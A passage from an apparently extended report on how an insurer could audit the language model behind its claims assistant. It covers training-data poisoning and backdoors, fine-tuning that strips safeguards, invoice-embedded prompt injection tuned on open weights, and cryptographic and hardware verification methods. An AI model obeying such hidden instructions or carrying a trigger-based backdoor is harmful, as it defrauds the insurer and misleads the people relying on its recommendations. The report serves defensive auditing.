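The amount of training data is another obstacle. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained research models on 550 billion tokens, which they did not expect to make the models competitive. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading that much text would take

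550 billion × 0.75 / 250 ≈ 1.65 billion minutes

or about 15,000 years of full-time work. Software can search much faster, but it has to know what to look for. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which the poisoned data did not contain the harmful text word for word, or in which a hidden ability stayed encrypted until a trigger appeared. Some developers also publish web addresses instead of the text itself, and the pages at those addresses can change. Even if an auditor finds poison, it may be unclear whether the developer planted it or collected it from the web by accident.

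Nobody can reliably predict a language model's behaviour by reading its weights, whereas a programmer can usually work out what a line of code does. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully open model must still trust its developer on two points: that the weights came from the published data and pipeline, and that the data contains no concealed backdoor. If closed models wrote some of the data, users must partly trust the makers of those models as well.

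This objection is convincing against the claim that publication lets customers verify a model as they would verify a program. It is weaker against the claim that publication helps auditors, because an audit can use evidence that falls short of proof. Customers also have to take less on trust than with a closed model. An insurer that runs a downloaded model itself does not have to trust anyone to serve the right version or to leave it unchanged.

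### Partial checks

An auditor can repeat part of a model's training instead of all of it, but only if the developer has published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The two will not match exactly, but a difference much larger than rounding would cause is a reason to investigate.

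Suppose training has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the auditor repeats ten at random, for about 1% of the original computing cost. If the developer secretly used different data in 100 intervals, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the developer changed only one interval, the chance of detection falls to 1%. A few poisoned documents might also change the weights too little to distinguish from rounding differences. Partial retraining is therefore better at exposing a largely false account of the training than a single act of sabotage.

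Open weights also allow white-box tests, such as looking for unusual patterns in the weights or in the model's internal activity. These tests have had mixed results so far. Microsoft's scanner caught most poisoned models, but Khilar's method failed on models built to evade it. Zingg and colleagues add that detectors often fail when the poison has no trigger, and conclude that open data and weights do "not meaningfully help" in detecting poisoned models.

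That conclusion seems too sweeping for post-training data. Lamerton and Roger's AI monitor detected poisoned conversations in small random samples of fine-tuning data. Post-training sets can also be small enough to read in full. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used 24,500 examples in total, which one person could read in about 410 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, at one example a minute. Commercial sets may be much larger, and readers can miss well-disguised poison. But a developer willing to publish only some of its data could help auditors more by releasing post-training examples than by releasing a similar amount of web text.

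Spelda and Stritecky point out that auditors with access to all of a model's training data can also choose test tasks that the model has not seen. If a model is closed or only its weights are public, nobody outside the developer can verify that the tasks are new to it. ModSleuth could find the overlap between Nemotron 3 Super's training data and a coding test only because NVIDIA had documented so much.

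Open training data matters most to the insurer when it compares models by their published scores. A high score for resisting malicious instructions is weaker evidence if the same attacks were in the training data. The auditor could search the data for the test questions and rewrite or discard any that appear. A simple text search would miss paraphrased questions, so the auditor would also need to look for passages with similar meaning.

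### Reviewers and attackers

Even for software, the evidence doesn't fully support the claim, often made by open-source supporters, that with enough reviewers, someone will spot every bug. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. Reviewers have also overlooked some flaws in public code for years.

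Open language models help defenders. Much of what researchers know about attacks on language models comes from studying open-weight ones, and this work has helped them understand closed models too. Reviewers can also read the ordinary code that comes with an open model and check it for malicious loading scripts, which some models on platforms such as Hugging Face include.

Attackers can use the same material. With the weights, they can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to defeat the model's safeguards. The training data shows which languages have few safety examples, and attacks tend to work better in those languages. The code for filtering the data can help them write poisoned training examples that pass the filter.

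A fraudster might hide an instruction in a plumber's invoice to make the claims assistant recommend approval. With a closed model, the fraudster has to practise on a live service, where each attempt may leave a record. With an open-weight model, the fraudster can try a million versions on a private copy and submit only the best one. The insurer's private system prompt and output checks might still defeat the attack, but the insurer would have had no warning. A closed model gives only partial protection, because attacks developed on one model sometimes work on others.

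Flaws are also harder to fix in a language model than in a program. A programmer can often correct a vulnerability by changing a few lines and sending users an update. Fine-tuning the model may only hide the flaw, and retraining it from scratch each time a flaw is found would cost too much. A closed provider can at least add a filter for all its customers or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install a filter or delete a copy.

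Zingg and colleagues judge that openness currently favours the attacker in attacks on a model's safeguards. They base this on a review of other people's experiments, and they call for research to measure how much each kind of openness raises the risk. They expect the balance to change as tools improve.

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards with little extra training. Spelda and Stritecky cite a study in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough. This is mainly a danger to the public, since a stranger's altered copy has no effect on the copy the insurer's claims assistant uses. But the same study found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards, so if the insurer fine-tunes a model on old claims, it should repeat its security tests afterwards.

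Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees with the July 2026 letter mainly about the danger to the public. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never sought to ban open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he accepts that open-weight models can give customers more control but rejects the claim that they necessarily make AI safer. He worries, for example, that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it could take years. Anthropic wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release. It sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, as do many of the letter's signatories.

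### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One response to removable safeguards is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text related to biological threats from the data they used to train language models with 6.9 billion parameters.

Their full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass straight into the training set. A small language model then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as likely to teach the unwanted knowledge. This second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that dropped every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining set.

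The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Some of the original questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together.

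On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated the safeguards the team had added to other models after training. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one.

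This result weakens the argument that open weights must give attackers access to all of a model's abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers also note that 10,000 steps is not many for someone who already has the equipment, although good training text may be hard to get. The questions and biology texts used in the tests cost more than $200,000 to create. The models were much less capable than leading ones, so the method may work differently at a larger scale.

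Filtering also seems to remove knowledge better than it removes tendencies. When other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be rude or to comply with a harmful request.

This distinction limits how much filtering helps the insurer. An instruction hidden in an invoice reaches the model through the prompt. The danger is the model's tendency to obey it, which doesn't depend on biological knowledge. Filtering could make it safer for a provider to publish its weights, but it would not make the claims assistant more resistant to fraud.

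### Costs for the provider and the customer

Publishing training data increases a developer's legal risk. The data often includes copyrighted text and personal details from the web, and once it is public, anyone can search for their own work or name. Zingg and colleagues say legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less data. Customers could suffer too if a lawsuit forced a model off the market or made its users liable.

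Publication can also reveal trade secrets. A company that spends heavily on choosing and cleaning data would give the results to its rivals. Owners of valuable private data are unlikely to let a developer publish it, so a developer committed to full openness might have to do without it and train a weaker model. A record of configuration changes would reveal much less.

The customer may have to accept a less capable model. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months. The State of AI cites reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, approached the performance of leading American models in July 2026. The insurer needs a model that can reliably summarise claims and spot missing documents, and that may not require the best one available.

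Some companies have done well with much smaller models. Spelda and Stritecky describe how LinkedIn adapted an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to match candidates with jobs. LinkedIn reported that the adapted model performed as well as or better than general models such as GPT-4o, at lower cost. Microsoft got good results from an even smaller model that turned requests about cloud hardware into code. These are the companies' own results from 2024. Both companies started with open-weight models whose training data was not public, so these cases are examples of control more than of full auditability.

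A model of this size does not need a data centre. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up

8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 gigabytes

which leaves room for a fairly long prompt on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. An insurer with thousands of claims a day would need more equipment and a backup.

Eiras and colleagues list staff, management time, computing power and extra security among the costs of running an open model, and conclude that whether it is cheaper overall depends on the organisation's experience. An insurer that hosts its own model can show its auditor the complete system prompt, the memory settings and the access logs. It also becomes responsible for getting them right, and a small insurer might do this less well than a specialist provider. An insurer that rents computers from a cloud company still does not control all of the serving stage.

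### Downloaded weights cannot be withdrawn

A customer with its own copy of the weights can keep using a model when the provider or a government cuts off access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, to comply.

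Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The suspension was temporary, but if the claims assistant had depended on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that evening through no fault of the insurer. Pinning the version would not have helped. The insurer would have needed its fallback service or staff who could process claims by hand.

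With downloaded weights, the insurer could have kept the assistant running for as long as it had the computers to do so. A hosted copy of an open-weight model offers less protection, because the host can withdraw it. A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and the insurer would depend on others for a better one.

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model that others have downloaded, which is a disadvantage when the model has a serious flaw. A closed provider that discovers a backdoor can shut the model down for all its customers within hours. If the insurer has downloaded the model, it may not hear about the backdoor, and nobody else can switch off its copy. Before relying on an open-weight model, the insurer should therefore assign someone to follow the developer's security notices and decide when to stop using the model.

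Permanent access also makes an audit easier to maintain. The auditor can calculate a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and record it in the audit opinion. A year later, the insurer can recalculate the hash to show that it still uses the audited file. Comparing the hash with the one the developer publishes also shows whether someone has tampered with the download, but not whether the original model was safe.

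### Which kind of openness helps with which question

How much openness to demand depends on what the auditor is trying to find out and who runs the model. Zingg and colleagues suggest that open weights may suit users who want to host and adapt a model, and that a closed model may suit users with little technical expertise. Where a regulator must approve every model, a developer could publish everything or give the regulator private access.

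An insurer that continues to buy a hosted service would gain most from a record of configuration changes. Its own tests show how the complete assistant behaves, but they cover only one version. With a reliable change record, the auditor would know when those results no longer applied. The provider would give up relatively little, since the record need not reveal the weights, the data or the filter rules.

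Checking whether other customers could read the insurer's claims requires openness about the platform's code and settings. Running the model on its own computers would protect the insurer better, because no other customers would use them. Open weights make this possible. They also let the insurer check whether the model has changed and keep a copy if the developer withdraws it.

Finding a hidden backdoor requires the model's weights and training data, and preferably checkpoints and a full history of the post-training examples. Few insurers could analyse all this themselves, so the main benefit would come from specialists who published their findings for everyone using the model. Specialists could find some backdoors but could not show that none remained, so a person would still have to approve each payment.

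Openness helps least with malicious instructions hidden in claimants' documents. The insurer's auditor can already test for these by attacking the assistant, and a fraudster could use published weights to prepare a better attack. For this risk, the insurer would do better to spend its money on limiting the assistant's permissions and checking its output than on moving to an open model.

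## Can a provider prove what it did without publishing it?

A provider that keeps its model secret can still give customers evidence about it. It can start by publishing a hash of the weights, which does not reveal them but commits the provider to them, because replacement weights would not match. The methods below use commitments, protected processors or approved auditors to let outsiders check a claim about secret material. They differ mainly in whom the insurer would still have to trust.

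### Component lists and scans

An AI bill of materials adds the model, its datasets and its test results to the list of components in a software bill of materials. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of three pilots that researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory ran to find out how much such a list helps with security.

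In the first pilot, the team designed a form with ten categories, from training data to limits on use. Completing the form did not mean that anyone understood the model's security. Many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to do at scale. The team then tried the form on the laboratory's own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, and found that many questions required information the publishers had never released. It concluded that a list of components does not show how they combine to create a weakness.

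The third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), replaced much of the form with automatic checks of the model's files. The researchers ran it on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. AIRS blocked a file in a format that can run malicious code, and it rejected a model file after the researchers changed a single byte. Its test for contaminated training data was much weaker, scoring 0.646 in a 30-item trial on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers treat such results only as a reason to look further. All these checks require the model's files, so the insurer could not run them on a closed model.

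### Following a signed record

A digital signature on a file's hash also shows who vouched for the file. The Open Source Security Foundation runs a project for signing model files this way. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the idea from a single file to a model's whole history.

Suppose the insurer's provider used Atlas, and a contractor delivered a set of post-training examples. A program on the provider's computers would hash the examples and sign a record of their arrival. The provider would then filter them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The filtering record would contain hashes of the examples before and after, and a hash of the arrival record. Training would add a record linking the filtered examples to the weights, and deployment would add one linking the weights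 to the service. Each record has the same form:

record(n) = signature on [hash of inputs, hash of outputs, hash of record(n − 1)]

If someone changed an early record, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next record. The records go in a log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. An auditor with access to the log could trace the served weights back to the contractor's examples without seeing the weights or the examples.

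Suppose the contractor had poisoned 90 of the examples before delivering them. Atlas would hash the poisoned file, and every later signature would be valid. The records would correctly show where the examples came from and that nobody had altered them since, but not that they were harmless. The records would be more useful after an attack, when an investigator could use them to identify the contractor and every other model trained on the same file.

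An auditor who relies on Atlas has to trust that the hardware works as designed, that companies protect their signing keys and that whoever runs the log is honest. Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning BERT, which is a small language model, and document-ranking systems based on models with about two billion parameters. The prototype added less than 8% overhead to training. Its protected environment ran on ordinary processors, and the researchers say attestation remains a problem for graphics processors, which do most AI training.

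### Attestation by a protected processor

When a machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts, its hardware calculates a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. It signs the measurement with a key that others can trace to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that extends TEE protection to graphics processors and encrypts the data travelling between the chips. The host computer's operating system cannot read the model or the customer's text.

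A measurement is of little use to the insurer unless someone has examined the software that was measured. A trusted auditor could inspect the provider's model and serving software in private, then publish the measurement that customers should expect. Before sending the burst-pipe claim, the insurer's software would request a signed measurement from the provider and stop if it didn't match the published one. This would detect any change to the measured files, including quantization, which statistical tests often miss. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says it is technically feasible to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could use such a proof to check whether earlier test results still apply.

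The measurement covers the software loaded at launch. It identifies the weights only if it includes them or if the measured software checks their hash, and it doesn't cover a system prompt that arrives later with a request. The claims-software company would also have to pass the signed measurement on to the insurer and attest its own software.

Attested software can still be faulty. If Cloudflare had attested the service that leaked customers' text, the measurement could have correctly identified the software and its memory settings, and the leak would have happened anyway.

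Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers would depend on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a TEE's design does not by itself protect against someone with physical access to the machine. This is a serious limitation when the provider or its cloud company is under suspicion. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its protection covers.

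Attestation adds little overhead when a provider serves a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts it at under 7% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud already sell protected machines. Attested training is less advanced. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a study that fine-tuned Llama 2 with less than 10% overhead, but Zingg and colleagues say that attested training has worked only for small models and fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. The highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose would need hardware checks of this kind.

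### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider commits to its weights, runs the model on a request, and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produce it. Anyone with the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof can check this claim. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns that the claim is true but nothing else about the weights.

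Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic says FlashProve's proofs could reveal a routing service that secretly substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who altered the answer. FlashProve has worked on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

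Even so, the method has advanced quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds per proof for a model with only seven billion parameters.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a competing system that handles models with 32 billion parameters. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 US cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If each of the insurer's 200,000 claims a year needed one such request, the proofs would cost

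200,000 × $0.064 = $12,800

FlashProve hides a model's weights, but Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits only open-weight models.

Both systems require exact arithmetic, so they prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the usual version at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The insurer would therefore have to audit the whole-number version, and the provider would have to serve it.

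The insurer should also ask how much of an answer a proof covers. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, so someone could change "reject" to "approve" elsewhere in a draft without failing the check. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply.

Song's *FlashProve-Next* addresses the configuration as well. The provider commits to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing words as well as its weights, then runs the model in its normal form. The proof checks a random sample of the calculations. A dishonest provider might generate many proofs and submit only a lucky one, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts. If half the calculations were wrong and each proof checked 105 of them, the chance that any attempt would succeed is at most

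2^64 × (1/2)^105 = 2^−41

or about one in two trillion. At the default settings, though, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has run development tests on one with four billion.

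None of these proofs would reveal a backdoor. If the committed model recommends approval whenever an invoice contains a secret code, the provider can still prove that this model produced the recommendation.

### Proving how the model was trained

A proof of training would link a model's weights to its training data. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a trainer keep a record of its work, including checkpoints, so that a verifier could repeat selected steps. The provider could show this record to one auditor without publishing it. But *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found ways to forge records that pass the check, and Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on.

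An auditor can apply a stricter check by repeating the entire training and comparing the final weights exactly. Different graphics processors round numbers differently, which can change the final weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer therefore calculates with extra digits and then rounds. This removes most differences, but machines can still round differently when a result is close to a boundary. For example, one machine might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The trainer records how it rounded these cases, and the auditor follows the record. The method produced identical weights on three types of graphics processor. The auditor must see all the training data, and everyone else must trust the auditor.

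Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the data private, but training involves far more calculation than answering a request. Each step runs the model, works out how to adjust the weights and then adjusts them. Proofs of fine-tuning are cheaper because they can cover a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties each proof to the origin of the data, one step took about 17 seconds to prove in the cheaper of two settings. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take

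10,000 × 16.8 seconds ≈ 47 hours

A laptop could check the combined proof in about 0.13 seconds.

Another way to avoid the cost is to prove something about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score on those questions without revealing the weights. This prevents the provider from training on the questions or testing a different model. The insurer's auditor would get a trustworthy score, but no information about the training data or about behaviour that the questions did not trigger.

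The table compares these methods. Liang and colleagues report the figure for Kaizen, an earlier system for image models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports the figure for VeriLoRA.

| Method | What it proves | Largest model shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The recorded training produces these weights | 117 million parameters in 2024; about 1 billion since | Repeating the training |
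| Kaizen | Each training step was correct | VGG-11, an image model | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step was correct | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen tests | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving the training of a leading model with existing methods would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving one day of training would take the same computers nearly 1,400 years. They propose a design in which the provider commits to its data and intermediate results during training, a separate device records the traffic between computers, and the auditor demands proofs of random steps. They expect the commitments and related changes to add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost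 of training, not counting the proofs themselves. The design has not been built. They think a working version is about 36 months away and list 13 problems that researchers would have to solve first.

Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the provider used the data it committed to. Someone would still have to check that data for poisoning.

### Questions answered on the provider's computers

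An auditor can search secret data without taking a copy. Some American government data centres already let approved researchers analyse data on a secure computer, and staff review the work before releasing any results. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* adapts this idea for remote audits of AI.

The provider loads its data or model onto a server and gives the auditor a fake version with the same structure. The auditor writes a program, tests it on the fake version, and sends the program to the provider for approval. If the provider approves, the program runs on the real data or model, and the auditor receives only the result.

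The insurer's auditor might ask how many post-training examples recommend approving a claim, and whether any unusual code recurs in them. If one eight-character code appeared in 90 examples, the auditor would have strong evidence of a backdoor without reading the rest of the data. The auditor could also run an AI monitor like the one Lamerton and Roger used to find poisoned conversations, though well-disguised poisoned examples could still escape both searches.

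This method depends heavily on the provider's cooperation, because the provider can refuse a question or load a cleaned copy of the data. A signed training record would help the auditor detect a cleaned copy, because the auditor's program could hash the loaded data and compare the result with the record. The insurer would see only the auditor's conclusion, so it would have to trust the auditor too.

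OpenMined's tutorial demonstrates the method on a log of an AI system's users, not on a large model, and reports no overhead measurements. Since the program runs without a cryptographic proof, the main requirements are probably computing time and staff to review each request.

### What each method would tell the insurer

| Insurer's question | Signed records | Attestation | Proofs | Controlled access |
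|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Which weights the provider deployed, but not which ones wrote a given answer | Yes, if the measurement covers the weights | Yes, for the part of the answer the proof covers | Only what the auditor could check during the audit |
| Which data trained it? | Yes, if every stage kept records | Yes for attested training, so far limited to small models and fine-tuning | Only for small models or fine-tuning | The auditor can search the data the provider loads |
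| Which configuration was active? | Only the settings in the records | Only the settings the measurement covers | Only if the provider commits to its settings | Yes, if the provider approves the question |
| Does it contain a backdoor? | No, but records can help trace one | No | No | Sometimes, by searching the data and weights |
| Available in December 2026? | Signing tools, yes; Atlas is a prototype | On sale for serving; research for training | Open-source prototypes for serving; research for training | Software exists, but the provider must agree |

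The methods work best together. An auditor with controlled access could search the training data and test the weights, and attestation could then show the insurer that the same weights were used to answer its request. The insurer would have to trust the auditor and the chip's manufacturer, but would no longer depend on the provider's word about which model it was using.

The insurer could ask for attested hosting now, because protected machines are already on sale, but the model provider and the claims-software company would both have to support it. According to noze, the evidence companies can show an auditor today is mostly logs, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not record customers' requests unless they turn logging on. If the claims assistant runs on Bedrock, the auditor should check that setting before asking for anything more advanced.
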